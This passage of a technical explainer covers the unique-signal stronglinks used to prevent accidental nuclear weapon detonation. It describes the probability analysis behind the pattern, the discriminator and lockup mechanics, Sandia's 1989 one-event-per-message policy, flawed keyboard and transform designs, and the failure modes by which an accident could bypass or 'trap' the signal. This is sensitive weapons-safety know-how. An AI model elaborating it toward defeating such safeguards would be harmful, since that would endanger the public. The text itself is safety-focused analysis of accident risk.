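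Spray and Cooper chose the signal's length by working back from the chance of failure allowed for each subsystem, which was one in a thousand per accident, or one in ten thousand on a stricter reading. The signal's own chance of failure had to stay within that limit even if weaknesses nobody had noticed made it up to a thousand times higher.

For a well-balanced pattern of 24 events, multiplying 1.2 in 10 million by the thousandfold margin gives about 1.2 in 10,000. That is about an eighth of the one-in-a-thousand limit, but slightly over the stricter limit. For 20 events, the same formula gives about 2 in a million, or 2 in a thousand with the margin, which exceeds the looser limit even before other kinds of failure are counted. So 24 is the shortest multiple of four that stays within the looser limit with the full margin applied. Spray and Cooper describe the choice as partly engineering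 judgment, which has "proven prudent and adequate."

These figures apply only to stronglinks that lock permanently. Sandia's first stronglink, the MC2969, accepts a third type of event that resets it, so a fault can produce more than one try. When the probabilities are small, the chance of an accidental opening is roughly the chance per try multiplied by the number of tries. The number of tries is the time the fault lasts divided by the time each try takes.

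A single accidental opening of the stronglink has to count as a failure of the safety system, even in the middle of a long series of wrong tries. Spray and Cooper reject the assumption that the next wrong sequence would undo the opening, because opening the stronglink could change the circuit in a way that cuts off further input. Some designs cut off input deliberately, for reliability.

They set the duration at 30 days and assumed that the fault was present when a crew loaded the weapon, went unnoticed, and operated the switch as fast as the mechanism allowed. If the design could tolerate such a fault for that long, the military would not need special operating restrictions.

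The MC2969's signal has 47 events, but operational constraints at the time left its pattern far from balanced. A random fault would have about 1 chance in 140 trillion of matching a perfectly balanced pattern of that length. Cooper gives the actual pattern's maximum probability as 7.8 in a billion per try, and a balanced pattern of 28 events would do equally well. At that probability, about 128,000 tries would bring the total chance to one in a thousand. Spread over 30 days, this allows one try every 20 seconds. The protection therefore depends on the device being slow as well as on the length of its signal, and Cooper notes that the device processes events at slow, mechanical speed.

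The margin for hidden weaknesses is also much smaller than in a stronglink that locks permanently. If Cooper's two-thirds allowance applied to every try, and the tries were independent, the chance that one of those 128,000 tries would open the stronglink would be about 40 percent. This assumption is pessimistic, but with the same allowance, the chance of opening is 1 in 40,000 for a 24-event signal with a single try.

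### What the 2003 task group found

By the early 2000s Cooper was the only person still working mainly on unique signals, and Sandia set up a group to widen the expertise and work on the unsolved mathematics. The group's report, *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (Cooper, Johnston and colleagues, 2003), examined seven 24-event patterns used in weapon designs and found no significant safety problem, but concluded that the patterns were "not as invulnerable to inadvertent generation by dependent processes as previously thought."

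Anna Johnston, a mathematician at Sandia, wrote a program to search for every 24-event pattern that met the main numerical rules. It found 356, and none of the patterns in use was among them. Johnston reported detailed results for five of the patterns in use. One did not meet the pair-balance rule, and all five had stretches that recurred in reverse order and exceeded the limit of seven events. The longest such stretch had 15.

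Johnston concluded only that either better patterns existed or the rules needed improvement. The rules may plausibly have been at fault, because the limits on repeats came from engineering experience and nobody had calculated how much danger an extra repeat would add. The failures show that the patterns in use had more internal regularity than their designers intended, but not how much risk this created.

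Johnston also worked out the shortest shift register that could produce each pattern. A long register sometimes gives the same output as several short ones combined, and an accident might imitate the short ones more easily, so Johnston broke each register down into its smallest parts. For the five patterns, the largest part had between 6 and 12 places. The search had found stronger candidates on this measure too, with the best of the 356 new patterns reaching 13. Cooper and colleagues judged the risk from shift registers to be minimal.

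Other kinds of dependence can weaken a pattern even when its pairs are balanced. Cooper described a simple rule that, for one of the patterns in use, gives four events from earlier ones. A fault that followed this rule would have to get only 20 events right by chance, which raises the odds of a match from about 1 in 17 million to about 1 in a million. Cooper added that one can construct a similar rule for any pattern, however carefully chosen. Sending each event separately is therefore part of the remedy.

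Elizabeth Hart, a student at Sandia that summer, compared every pair among the seven patterns in use and five of Johnston's new ones. Of the 66 pairs, only nine stayed within every limit on resemblance, and eight of those included at least one new pattern. The group still reported no significant problem with the set in use, so it evidently regarded the limits as goals rather than strict requirements. It also warned that some new patterns did badly when paired with existing ones. A pattern that looks better on its own may therefore be a worse choice for a weapon whose other stronglink already has a fixed pattern.

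The group's most reassuring result concerned weapons that combine two signals, event by event, to make the pattern for a stronglink. Roy Baty and Cooper checked whether two poor patterns, each easy for a fault to produce, could combine into a good one. For each of the seven patterns, they scored both patterns in each of the 8,388,608 pairs that would produce it, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The patterns in use scored between 94 and 100. In every pair, at least one pattern scored 46 or more, which Baty and Cooper considered well above the range of patterns known to be unsafe, though they acknowledged that they had not fully validated the scale.

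Allan White of NASA looked for a more general limit on what a fault could do. White modeled a fault as a machine that moves between internal states, with a certain probability for each move, and produces an A or a B each time. The formula for pairs covers a machine with two states. With enough states, a machine can produce any pattern with certainty, by having one state for each event. The odds can therefore be limited only if the number of states is limited, and White pointed out that the size of the damaged equipment need not correspond to the number of states needed to model it.

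## How a stronglink reads the signal

A well-chosen pattern protects the weapon only if the stronglink checks every event in it and opens for no other pattern. Plummer and Greenwood list four parts in a stronglink: a driver, a discriminator, an element that passes or blocks the firing energy, and a monitor that reports the device's state. The driver turns electrical pulses into motion. A simple direct or alternating current can move it, so an accident that supplies such a current could move it too. Designers therefore put the discriminator between the driver and the energy path, so that firing energy can pass only if the movements come in the right order.

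### From a pulse to a movement

Most stronglinks have two drivers on separate circuits. The drivers are usually solenoids, which are coils that move a piece of iron when current flows. *A Unidirectional Rotary Solenoid as Applied to Stronglinks*, a 1988 paper by the Sandia engineer Kenderdine, describes the rotary type then in production. A pulse turns the rotor 24 degrees, against a spring, until it hits a stop pin. When the pulse ends, the spring turns the rotor back. A pawl, or hinged catch, picks up the next tooth of a ratchet wheel on the outward stroke and moves the wheel forward one position on the return, so each pulse counts as one event. Designers chose rotary solenoids because they are easier to balance against sudden acceleration than straight-line ones.

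One production stronglink uses a single solenoid and a clock mechanism. The two types of event are pulses of 100 and 400 milliseconds. The solenoid releases the clock, which shifts gears according to how long the power stays on.

### A correct event and a wrong one

According to Spray and Cooper, the discriminator holds the pattern in steel teeth. The teeth can check a signal but cannot send one. In the first design Kenderdine describes, a wheel has two rows of teeth around its rim, one for A events and one for B events. Where one row has a tooth, the other has a gap. Each row passes through its own gate, and one gate is open whenever the other is closed.

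Suppose the wheel carries the previous section's pattern E, which begins ABAAAB. The first position has a tooth in the A row and a gap in the B row. An A event opens the A gate, closes the B gate and advances the wheel. The tooth passes through the open gate, the gap passes the closed one, and the device is ready for the second event.

The next tooth is in the B row. A B event would switch the gates and let the tooth through. If another A event arrives instead, the B gate stays closed and the wheel drives the tooth into it. The tooth jams there and holds the gate shut, so a later B event has no effect.

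Another design has no gates. Its ratchet wheel has shallow teeth for driving and deep "penalty" teeth, both arranged to match the pattern. With the correct signal, the pawl pushes only on shallow teeth and skips over the deep ones. After a wrong event, the pawl drops into a deep tooth, where it sticks and blocks the wheel.

Kenderdine proposed a third arrangement, the spur-gear discriminator. It has two stacks of gear segments side by side, one for A events and one for B events, each with four levels. Both stacks turn in the same direction, unlike ordinary meshing gears, so their teeth move toward each other where the stacks meet. If two teeth on the same level arrive there together, they jam, and catches stop either stack from backing away.

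At the start, an A tooth is at the meeting point on one level. A B event would bring a B tooth up against it and lock the device. The correct A event moves the A tooth out of the way, so the B tooth can pass at the next step. A second A event would lock the device by bringing an A tooth up against a B tooth already in place on a different level. The rest of the pattern works the same way.

Kenderdine considered this design safer because at least one tooth is always in the other stack's path. In the older designs, how firmly the mechanism resisted depended on the exact position of the gate or the depth of the pawl. The gears also never touch when the signal is correct, which should reduce wear and friction. However, the evidence was limited because budget cuts in October 1988 restricted testing to bench runs of two prototypes and measurements of two solenoids.

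### Lockup

Once a wrong event locks the mechanism, someone has to reach the device and reset it by hand. Kenderdine rejected stepper motors partly because they can run backwards, and a single-try device must not be able to "back out" of a locked position.

The exception is the stronglink with the single solenoid and clock, which resets on a 1,200-millisecond pulse. The other stronglinks also accept an electrical reset for testing, but only after the correct signal has enabled them.

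Permanent lockup makes the weapon less reliable, because if the mechanism misreads one pulse during an authorized use, the stronglink stays shut and the weapon will not work. So the drivers have to count pulses accurately in normal conditions as well as resist false signals in an accident.

### Passing energy without a wire

In the first generation of stronglinks, developed in the early 1970s, the correct signal closed electrical contacts, and current flowed through them to charge the capacitor that fires the detonators. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a high enough voltage can jump the gap between open contacts. Lightning could therefore send energy through a stronglink that had never received its signal.

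Second-generation magnetic stronglinks avoid this by splitting a transformer in two. A transformer passes energy between two coils through a changing magnetic field, so the coils do not need to touch. In Kenderdine's description, one half sits outside the exclusion region and the other inside, with a disk between them. The disk is a laminate of copper and steel that blocks the field except at small windows of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. In the safe position, solid metal lies between the two halves. The correct signal turns the disk until the windows line up, letting energy cross. No wire passes through the barrier at this point, so lightning has no conductor to follow.

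The ferrite windows were hard to make. Each is a pair of half-moons that workers ground from a solid disk, and many cracked. Kenderdine reported continuing studies of other materials, including thin ribbons of iron and nickel.

### Why the parts are mechanical

Plummer and Greenwood write that stronglinks have remained mechanical because mechanisms are predictable, and Sandia Lab News' 2013 article *Stronglinks* gives the same reason. An electronic lock would have to store the pattern, and its place in the pattern, in circuits. Cooper notes that a power glitch or a burst of radiation can upset a memory, which may then settle on whatever data it has held most often. In an electronic stronglink, that data could be the correct pattern. A steel tooth keeps its shape until it melts or breaks, and engineers can measure the heat or force required.

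Mechanical parts have problems too, especially when designers shrink them to fit older weapons. Plummer and Greenwood report that with conventional machining, errors in the smallest parts approach a quarter of the size of the features, and looseness between parts becomes a serious concern. By 1998 Sandia was also using chip-manufacturing methods, which can form features a thousandth of a millimeter across, to build tiny silicon gears and a pop-up mirror for controlling light, so the lock was still mechanical.

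### When one input counts as several events

The calculations in the previous section assume that each input moves the discriminator at most one position. This did not always hold in some development units that Kenderdine describes. The solenoid had more energy than the spring could absorb, so the rotor bounced off its stop pin and the ratchet sometimes registered two pulses instead of one. Engineers had to damp the wheel to control this.

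Double counting is a reliability problem where the pattern has a single A followed by a B, because the extra A locks the device. Within a run of three As, it is a safety problem, because the device registers a correct event that was never sent.

Cooper describes stronglinks in which one input could set off a longer run of events. Some ran only under a particular environmental stress, and some could run only through events of the same type. Newer designs include "anti-run tabs" to prevent this. Some people argued that a device that tended to run was safer, and that random behavior was still the worst case.

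Cooper used a counterexample to disprove the rule that no independent bias can do better than randomness against a balanced pattern. Suppose that 66 percent of inputs produce one A, 23 percent produce one B, and 11 percent produce four Bs at once. For a 24-event pattern with two runs of four Bs, the chance of a match is about 2.4 in 10 million. That is four times the chance with a fair coin, though the absolute increase is small.

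Kenderdine's own solenoid raises a related problem. It turns in only one direction, advancing the discriminator once when the power comes on and again when it goes off. This design cut the time needed to enable the stronglink from 1,200 to 600 milliseconds. Kenderdine argued that the pattern was still just as unique because the number of possible combinations had not changed.

Cooper later analyzed an unnamed design from about 1990 that was never put into use. It read its signal in the same way, with alternate events on each line sent as a rise and a fall in voltage. The number of combinations was unchanged, but the events were no longer independent, because a line that has gone high can only go low next. The maximum pattern probability rose from 1.2 to 5.1 in 10 million, and Cooper found that the loss of protection grew when the events a fault produced could depend on more than one earlier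 event.

The most serious case is a driver that keeps moving for as long as the power stays on. The piezoelectric motors proposed for stronglinks up to 2002, which use materials that change shape under a voltage, worked this way. If a pulse of a certain length advances one event, a pulse four times as long advances four. Cooper shows that 12 pulses of suitable lengths, applied alternately to the A and B lines, could then complete a 24-event pattern. The worst fault with a memory of one pulse would succeed about 2.1 times in 100,000, nearly 180 times the rate for separate events. With Spray and Cooper's thousandfold margin for hidden weaknesses, the chance rises to about 2 in 100, far above the limit of one in a thousand for the whole subsystem.

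A pulse that is too short can leave the mechanism partway through an A event, with the A not yet registered but a B no longer possible. The analysis does not account for such an input, which is neither an event nor a non-event.

### Ways around the signal

An accident could defeat a stronglink without imitating the signal. It might crush the mechanism until the gate opens, or send current along a path that avoids the gate. The detonator cables are one such path, because they run from the firing set (the unit that holds the capacitor) through the barrier around the nuclear explosive. If a crash tore the firing set away, stray current could enter the exposed cables and bypass any stronglink inside the firing set.

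Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives, developed a stronglink for this case. Plummer and Greenwood explain that it keeps a small explosive pellet out of line with the detonator and the main charge until the correct signal rotates the pellet into place between them. Until then, the explosion should not reach the main charge even if the detonator fires. Two weapons used this device together with a contact stronglink in the firing set.

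Cooper combines the three ways of defeating a safety subsystem in one equation:

P(B) = P(I) + P(M)[1 − P(I)] + P(E)[1 − P(I)][1 − P(M)]

Here B means a bypass of the subsystem by any route, not a type of event. P(I) is the chance that the accident produces the correct information, meaning the pattern. P(M) and P(E) are the chances of a mechanical and an electrical bypass, respectively. The terms in square brackets prevent double counting when more than one of these happens in the same accident.

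The total chance of failure cannot be smaller than the largest of its three parts, which are the chances of a mechanical bypass, an electrical bypass, and an accident producing the correct signal, P(I). If each bypass has a chance of 4 in 10,000, and P(I) is about 1.2 in 10 million for a well-balanced 24-event pattern, the total is about 8 in 10,000. Reducing P(I) to zero would lower that total by less than one part in 6,000. Lengthening the pattern would therefore barely improve safety. Stronger housings and weaklinks placed close to the stronglink would help much more.

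Designers still want the signal's share this small because of the thousandfold margin for hidden weaknesses. If those weaknesses used up the whole margin, the total would rise to about 9.2 in 10,000, still within the subsystem's limit. Cooper points out that designers face practical limits in strengthening a device against fire and impact, but can make the signal as improbable as they need. They therefore leave nearly all of the allowance to the hardware.

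The equation assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent, but this matters much less than it does for two stronglinks in series. Any one of the failures is enough to make a subsystem fail, so the total probability cannot exceed the sum of the three, even if the failures are correlated. Finding trustworthy values for P(M) and P(E) is harder, since they depend on how real hardware responds to a crash.

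### Stronglinks in current weapons

By 2013 the Kansas City Plant had built 1,000 stronglinks for the W76-1, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. According to Sandia Lab News, the warhead's firing system has a switch that responds to the missile's acceleration and two stronglinks, one electrical and one magnetic. The electrical stronglink has 250 parts of 180 kinds. Workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

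The article also said that Sandia would include stronglinks in its updates of the W88 warhead and the B61 bomb. Production of the updated W88 has since ended, according to Seapower's *As W88 Warhead Production Ends Sandia Looks to Next Phase*. The B61 program led to the B61-12 and then to a higher-yield version, the B61-13. Sandia National Laboratories' *B61-13 1st Production Unit Completed Ahead of Schedule* (2025) says the new bomb will keep the "modern safety, security and accuracy features" of the B61-12, so it very probably has stronglinks, although that phrase doesn't name them. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American stockpile, reported that the year's B61-13 work was ahead of schedule.

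Sandia is still studying how the mechanisms move. *Design and simulation of a unique signal mechanism* (1982) compared results from Sandia's own simulation program with experiments on a mechanism that locked after a wrong pattern. *Evaluation of Unique Signal Stronglink Performance with Simcenter 3D and HEEDS* (Massey, Grange and colleagues, 2024) evaluated stronglinks with commercial engineering software instead.

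## How the signal must travel from source to stronglink

A stronglink checks events one at a time, but this gives little protection if the equipment ahead of it can deliver the whole pattern at once. An aircraft computer that held all 24 events in memory might release them in the right order because of a single fault, and the stronglink would open exactly as designed. Spray and Cooper therefore set three rules for the channel:

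1. It must carry each event individually.
2. It must hold no knowledge of the correct pattern.
3. It must treat every event in the same way.

Engineers can leave the channel out of their accident analysis only if it follows all three.

### Sending each event by itself

Stan Spray explained the first rule in the late 1980s with an example that Cooper recounts. Suppose a control point has to send a critical message by telephone, and the message is the word "Albuquerque." Crossed lines could connect the receiver to somebody else's conversation. People say "Albuquerque" on the telephone, and nobody can prevent this or reliably estimate how often it happens. If the receiver acts on the whole word, hearing it once over a crossed line is enough to trigger the action by mistake.

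If the sender instead makes eleven calls and gives one letter in each, the lines would have to cross eleven times and supply the right letter every time. The word would still make a poor unique signal, partly because it contains seven different letters, but how often people say it in conversation no longer matters much. Spray and Cooper add that a telephone network may split a long message into packets and deliver them in a different order, which cannot happen when the network has only one event to carry.

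Cooper also gives the example of a wheel with four equal sectors, each carrying a randomly chosen number from 0 to 3. If the signal is one particular number and the wheel is spun once, the chance of a match averages 1/4 over all possible wheels. But one wheel in 256 has the required number in every sector, and on that wheel a match is certain. If the signal is instead an odd number followed by an even number, on two separate spins, the average chance falls to 3/16. No wheel gives a chance above 1/4, because a wheel with more odd numbers has fewer even ones.

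Separate spins help only if the pattern requires a change. Two odd numbers in a row have an average chance of 5/16, and some wheels produce them every time. The first rule and the design of the pattern therefore depend on each other.

A smoothly varying source can also produce related values. Cooper, for example, reproduced a real pattern by adding three sine waves. The strongest wave repeats about every three samples, the next about every 25 and the weakest about every six. Taking 24 evenly spaced samples of the sum, and writing A when it is negative and B otherwise, gives the pattern exactly. A small change could break the match, since the seventh sum is only about 0.04 above zero, while the three waves together could reach 2.1. But oscillators are common in weapon systems and aircraft.

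Sending the events separately makes such a source less dangerous, because the more that happens between two events, the weaker the link between their values. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a cube that has three A faces and three B faces, with one pair of opposite faces both A and another pair both B. Someone throws the cube, reads the top face, tips the cube onto a neighboring side in a random direction, and reads the top face again. The chance of an A followed by a B is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for two fair coin tosses. With two tips between readings the chance is 5/24, with three it is 13/48, and further tips bring it closer to 1/4.

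They conclude that sending events at separate and unrelated times would remove every kind of dependence they had identified, but admit that unrelated times are "not easily assured." A computer that sent 24 separate messages on a fixed schedule would comply with the first rule, yet a steady oscillation could still reach the stronglink as evenly spaced samples. Designers therefore still need a pattern that simple oscillations are unlikely to match.

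### Keeping the pattern out of the channel

Storing the pattern is dangerous for two reasons. First, a damaged computer might send its stored copy to the stronglink. Second, Spray and Cooper warn that faulty equipment could use the stored pattern as a filter, comparing each sequence with it and discarding the wrong ones. The stronglink would then never receive a wrong event and never lock, so a fault could keep producing sequences until one matched.

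The rule also covers partial knowledge of the pattern, including anything that would help identify a wrong one. Spray and Cooper suggest asking which parts of the channel would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Those parts contain knowledge of the current pattern.

Knowledge of the pattern can enter the computer through a feature meant for reliability. A designer might add a table that tells the computer how to interpret garbled inputs. If the table turned each successive garbled input into the correct event for that position in the pattern, 24 garbled inputs would open the stronglink. Spray and Cooper prefer to let one designated bit decide between A and B and ignore the rest. The computer could also choose the event type whose code differs from the input in fewer bits, but if the codes for A and B differ in an even number of bits, an input can be equally close to both.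 The designer then needs a rule for ties, which could bring knowledge of the pattern back in.

For similar reasons, crews cannot use the real signal for routine tests or training. A complex system might store a copy, which could still be there when somebody connected a live weapon. Spray and Cooper recommend testing with a deliberately bad pattern instead, ABB repeated eight times. It is periodic and has twice as many Bs as As, so no real signal should resemble it. A second test with BAA repeated eight times then confirms that the channel can carry either type of event at every position.

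### Treating every event alike

The third rule is that the channel must not count events or label them by position. A processor that could identify the seventeenth event could apply a special rule to it, which would be another way of storing part of the pattern. Position labels would also let a memory device sort events by number when it should pass them on in the order they arrived.

Digital equipment often sends a message more than once in case a copy is lost, so the receiver has to distinguish a repeated A from a second A in the pattern. Numbering the events would solve this but break the rule. Spray and Cooper instead attach a single bit that flips with each new event. The receiver moves on to the next event if the bit has changed and otherwise treats the message as a repeat. Unlike a number, the bit does not show how far the signal has progressed. Only the source device and the stronglink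 need to know when the signal is complete.

### Digital buses and the 1989 policy

A plain wire makes the first rule easy to follow because pulses travel along it one after another in a fixed order. Digital equipment does not guarantee that order. According to Cooper, it became clear in the mid-1980s that future aircraft and missiles would communicate with their weapons digitally. Their computers handled words (fixed-size groups of bits) of up to 32 bits, and one message could contain many words. Since 24 two-way choices need only 24 bits, a unique signal could fit in a single word. Communications engineers were tempted to pack it that way, and Curt Mueller was the first to point out that this conflicted with the safety principles.

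If all the events are stored in one word, they share one location in the computer's memory. Spray and Cooper warn that a program could fetch that word by mistake, even if another program had stored the same number there for an unrelated purpose. Packing the events into one message is also dangerous, because many devices share a digital bus and identify their messages by address. In an accident, the weapon might accept a message that another device had sent to a different receiver.

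Each event has to occupy the largest unit that the equipment handles at once, usually a word inside a computer and a complete message on a bus. If each event occupied only a small section of a word, the computer could still move the whole word in one operation. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* recommended in 1988 that each event travel at the highest level of the communication protocol.

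Many people at Sandia examined the question, and five department managers reviewed the results. Three directors, Heinz Schmitt, Herm Mauney and Gene Ives, then set out Sandia's policy in a letter dated September 18, 1989. Cooper quotes their conclusion that the 24 events of each human-intent signal "need to be sent as one event per message." They called this a conservative approach that would keep the number of safety-critical components small and remove the need to analyze how the communication system would behave in accidents.

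The policy cost little. Spray and Cooper point out that 24 messages, sent on rare occasions, would hardly affect a modern high-speed bus.

### Eight keystrokes, 47 events

Keyboards raised the same problem because no operator wants to enter dozens of events by hand. Cooper describes several designs from outside Sandia, one of which sent the MC2969's 47-event signal. That signal consists of eight runs that alternate between the two event types. The operator entered the length of each run on a hexadecimal keyboard, which has 16 keys for the numbers 0 to 15. Each keystroke loaded a number into a counter, and the circuit sent one pulse for every step as the counter ran down to zero, so one of the keystrokes produced 13 events. After each run, the circuit switched from short pulses to long ones, or back again.

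The designers assumed that an accident would produce keystrokes independently and at random, with all 16 keys equally likely. The chance of getting eight correct keystrokes is then

(1/16)⁸ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 2.3 in 10 billion. Cooper tried other assumptions. The correct entry uses only seven different keys, so Cooper gave the first keystroke a chance of 1/7. Based on the layout of the keyboard, Cooper then supposed that four of the remaining keystrokes each had a chance of 1/2 of following correctly, and the other three a chance of 3/4. The result is

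1/7 × (1/2)⁴ × (3/4)³

which Cooper gives as 3.7 in 1,000. This is about 16 million times the designers' figure, and almost four times the limit for a whole safety subsystem.

Cooper does not claim that this answer is right either. Chances of 1/2 and 3/4 are on the high side, and the calculation has no more evidence behind it than the designers' own. But nothing about the keyboard rules them out, so the calculated safety depends almost entirely on a guess about how accidents produce keystrokes.

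Spray and Cooper got a worse figure by treating the keystrokes as events and applying the formula for the maximum pattern probability. One key in the sequence is followed by two different keys at different times, while every other key has at most one successor. A fault that generates each keystroke from only the previous one could therefore succeed as often as one time in four. When the 47 events travel separately, the corresponding probability is 7.8 in a billion.

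Adding keys would improve the designers' result but would not change Spray and Cooper's. Perry D'Antonio of Sandia asked the analysts who had presented the original figure whether surrounding the keyboard with many more unused keys would make it seem even safer.

Expanding the keystrokes also keeps some wrong patterns from reaching the stronglink and locking it. There are 2⁴⁷ possible sequences of 47 events (about 141 trillion) but only 16⁸ possible keyboard entries (about 4.3 billion), so the expansion circuit can produce at most one sequence in 32,768. It cannot produce a simple alternation, ABAB and so on, because that has far more than eight runs. Damaged circuitry might easily generate this alternation, which would lock the stronglink, but if the fault is on the keyboard's side of the expansion circuit, the alternation cannot reach the stronglink. Designers often put the expansion circuit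 near the weapon, so most of the channel may be on the keyboard's side.

Only about 2 percent of the possible entries produce exactly 47 events. Some of the others would leave the stronglink unlocked and partway open.

Another design used five keystrokes to produce 48 events, enough for two stronglinks with 24 events each. Its software stored the digits, selected them in different orders, combined them with stored constants and discarded most of the resulting bits. Cooper traced the calculation and found that the result depended only on whether each digit was odd or even. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit entries, 3,125, or 1 in 32, could open both stronglinks. Random guesses at two unrelated 24-event patterns would both be correct only about once in 280 trillion tries. Using the same keystrokes for both signals also destroyed the intended independence of the two subsystems. Cooper writes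 that none of this was intentional and that the program's complexity had hidden it.

A keyboard with two keys, one for A and one for B, would follow the channel rules if the operator pressed a key for every event. Spray and Cooper dismiss this as impractical because people would make too many mistakes. They conclude that designers should avoid keyboards and let the operator insert a separate component that carries the pattern.

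Contractors also proposed adding software checks to make up for systems that did not follow the rules. Cooper describes a design in which 429 tests had to succeed before any event could pass, such as tests of a switch position, the message address and every bit in the codes for the 24 events. The designers multiplied the odds as if the tests were independent. If each test had an even chance of passing by accident, that would make the chance of passing all of them 2⁻⁴²⁹, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³⁰. But every test reported its result through the same bit in the computer, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. If that bit stuck at 0, all 429 tests would pass.

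### Confirming the pattern without storing it

Some weapons carried by aircraft include a buffer, a memory that holds the events of the intent signal until the crew releases the weapon. If the crew calls off the attack, it can erase the buffer, which is easier than returning a stronglink to its safe position after it has moved. Spray and Cooper treat the buffer as an exception to their approach that needs special care, because it stores all the events together.

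The crew also needs to know whether the buffer contains the right pattern. Storing a copy of the pattern for comparison would break the second channel rule, so several weapons used a one-way transform, a calculation that is easy to perform and hard to reverse. The weapon applies the transform to the contents of the buffer and sends back the result, which someone can compare with the expected result. Cooper suggests that the expected result could be kept in a log book outside the communication system. Even if a fault gave access to the expected result, getting the pattern from it would require reversing the calculation.

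The first version of the transform, from the late 1970s, was not very hard to reverse. It took eight bits at a time, shifted them one place to the left, and compared the shifted copy with the original, writing 0 where two bits agreed and 1 where they differed. For example, 01000010 shifts to 10000100, and comparing the two gives 11000110. The real version also mixed in a fixed starting value. Comparing the result with all seven shifted copies of itself, one after another, restores the original, so reversing the transform uses the same two operations as performing it. Without the starting value, running the original step seven more times also restores the eight bits, so a program stuck in a loop could do it.

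Sandia later developed transforms that were less similar to their inverses. One from the late 1980s raises a fixed number to a power that represents the pattern, then keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. Recovering the power from the remainder is considerably harder than undoing the shifts. Cooper still listed one-way transforms as a concern in 2002, because nobody can know every way to reverse one. A moderately difficult transform may be enough for safety, since an accident is not a deliberate attempt to break a code. But engineers would still have to show that no damaged circuit is likely to perform the inverse by chance, and the channel rules exist to make that analysis unnecessary.

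### Why a yes-or-no answer is dangerous

A transform of a 24-event pattern produces 24 bits. Some systems returned only one bit to the operator, for "correct" or "incorrect." This requires the weapon system to store the transformed version of the correct pattern and make the comparison itself, so it contains a device that can recognize the correct signal. That is a drawback of the one-bit design, which otherwise seems safer because a single bit reveals less.

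Cooper describes a possible accident in which a fault feeds random sequences into the transform while a short circuit or software error connects the answer bit to the stronglink's input. Events then pass only when the answer is "correct." The stronglink receives none of the wrong sequences, so it never locks, and the fault can keep feeding in new ones. Cooper calls this "trapping" the correct pattern.

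To compare one-bit answers with longer ones, Cooper modeled a transform that receives two 24-event signals. Cooper assumed that the accident has already created the trap and that it supplies power and a stream of inputs. Each try takes 20 milliseconds, based on component designers' "very rough" estimates, so about 130 million tries fit in a month. The lower chance in each row of the table is for the simplest kind of dependence between bits, and the higher one allows for more complicated kinds.

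| Length of answer | Chance of producing the right answer bits per try | Cooper's chance of failure in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 to 2/3 | Practically certain |
| 24 bits | 1.2 in 10 million to 2.5 in 100,000 | Practically certain |
| 48 bits | 1.2 in 100 trillion to 5.3 in 10 billion | 1.6 in a million to 1.4 in 10,000 |

Cooper warns against expecting "absolute quantitative accuracy" but considers the comparisons meaningful. Even the comparisons need some caution. The highest figure for a 48-bit answer does not follow from the model, since 130 million tries at 5.3 in 10 billion each give a total chance of about 7 in 100. The certainty in the first row reflects the odds of producing the answer bit, but a fault that only set this bit to "correct" would not have produced the pattern. On the other hand, Cooper says longer answers would make the trap harder to create, and the model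 does not account for this.

The danger remains if the calculation uses the odds of the pattern itself. In 130 million independent tries, a random source would match a particular 24-event pattern about eight times on average, so a working trap would almost certainly catch the pattern within a month. If the source had to match both 24-event patterns in the same try, the chance would fall to between about 2 in a million and 7 in 100. The greatest uncertainty is how often an accident would create the trap at all, and Cooper assumes that it does.

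The MC2969 also has contacts that report its state, but it is much slower, and Cooper estimates that trapping would take about a month to become a safety problem there. An electronic transform can make far more tries in the same time.

It is safer to send back as many bits as there are events and compare them at the operator's end. In 1989 Cooper called such replies "verification patterns" and said they could support acceptable safety if properly used. Spray and Cooper prefer not to use a transform. In their procedure, the weapon does not need to store the enabling pattern. It returns the contents of the buffer, and the operator's equipment compares them with a harmless "safe" pattern that it always stores. The equipment can recognize the enabling pattern only while the separate component containing it is inserted. If neither pattern matches, the operator sees "unknown" or "not safe."

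### Where encryption is allowed

Sandia's two main reports on unique signals appear to disagree about encryption. In the 1992 report, Spray and Cooper allowed a unique signal to cross an encrypted channel when security requires it. Ten years later, Cooper wrote that the pattern "cannot be encrypted," and ruled out protecting it with error-correcting codes, reordering it or transforming it in any way.

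The earlier statement, unlike the later one, concerns the container that carries a single event. Many encryption methods work on blocks of data, and Spray and Cooper require each block to represent no more than one event and to be independent of its neighbors. The equipment encrypts an A event, sends it, decrypts it and passes it on before handling the next event. This keeps the events in order, and a single fault can release only one of them.

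Cooper's ban applies to encrypting the pattern as a whole. If equipment encrypted all 24 events together, the decryption unit would release the complete pattern after receiving one correct block. Sandia's engineers would also have checked the wrong sequence, because the encrypted form of a good pattern might be a simple repetition that a damaged circuit could easily produce. The decryption unit would then turn that repetition into the signal that opens the stronglink.

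The same distinction explains why Spray and Cooper allow error correction within a single event and Cooper forbids it across the pattern. It also permits one-way transforms, because they work on a copy that goes back to the operator, and the stronglink still needs the original events.

Requiring independent blocks limits the choice of encryption method. Many common methods link each block to the previous one or to a running count, so that identical messages look different in transit. Either link, used across events, would break the channel rules, because the equipment would handle each event according to what came before it or its position in the sequence. Independent blocks avoid this, but unless the equipment adds something random to each block, an eavesdropper sees the same encrypted block for every A and another for every B. This matters little for secrecy, because the pattern is usually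 unclassified.

Spray and Cooper's view that encryption adds nothing to accident safety follows from where faults can occur. A decryption unit may stop an outsider without the key from inserting events, but a fault between that unit and the stronglink can still produce an A or B event.

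## Who or what may send the signal

The channel rules guard against a pattern that arises on the way to the weapon, but not against the source device sending the real signal by mistake, so Spray and Cooper treat the source separately. They distinguish "intent" subsystems, in which a person enters the signal directly, from "trajectory" subsystems, in which equipment generates or releases it after sensing the expected flight. Both kinds must trace back to a human act. In a trajectory subsystem, that act is launching or dropping the weapon, and the resulting motion triggers the signal.

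U.S. Department of Defense rules prohibit storing the intent pattern, which a person must enter, in the weapon. They allow the trajectory pattern to be stored there, and the weapon's flight-sensing equipment often holds it. In an accident, the correct pattern for one of the two stronglinks may therefore already be inside the weapon, and safety then depends on the sensors not releasing it.

### Why an expected flight is weak evidence of intent

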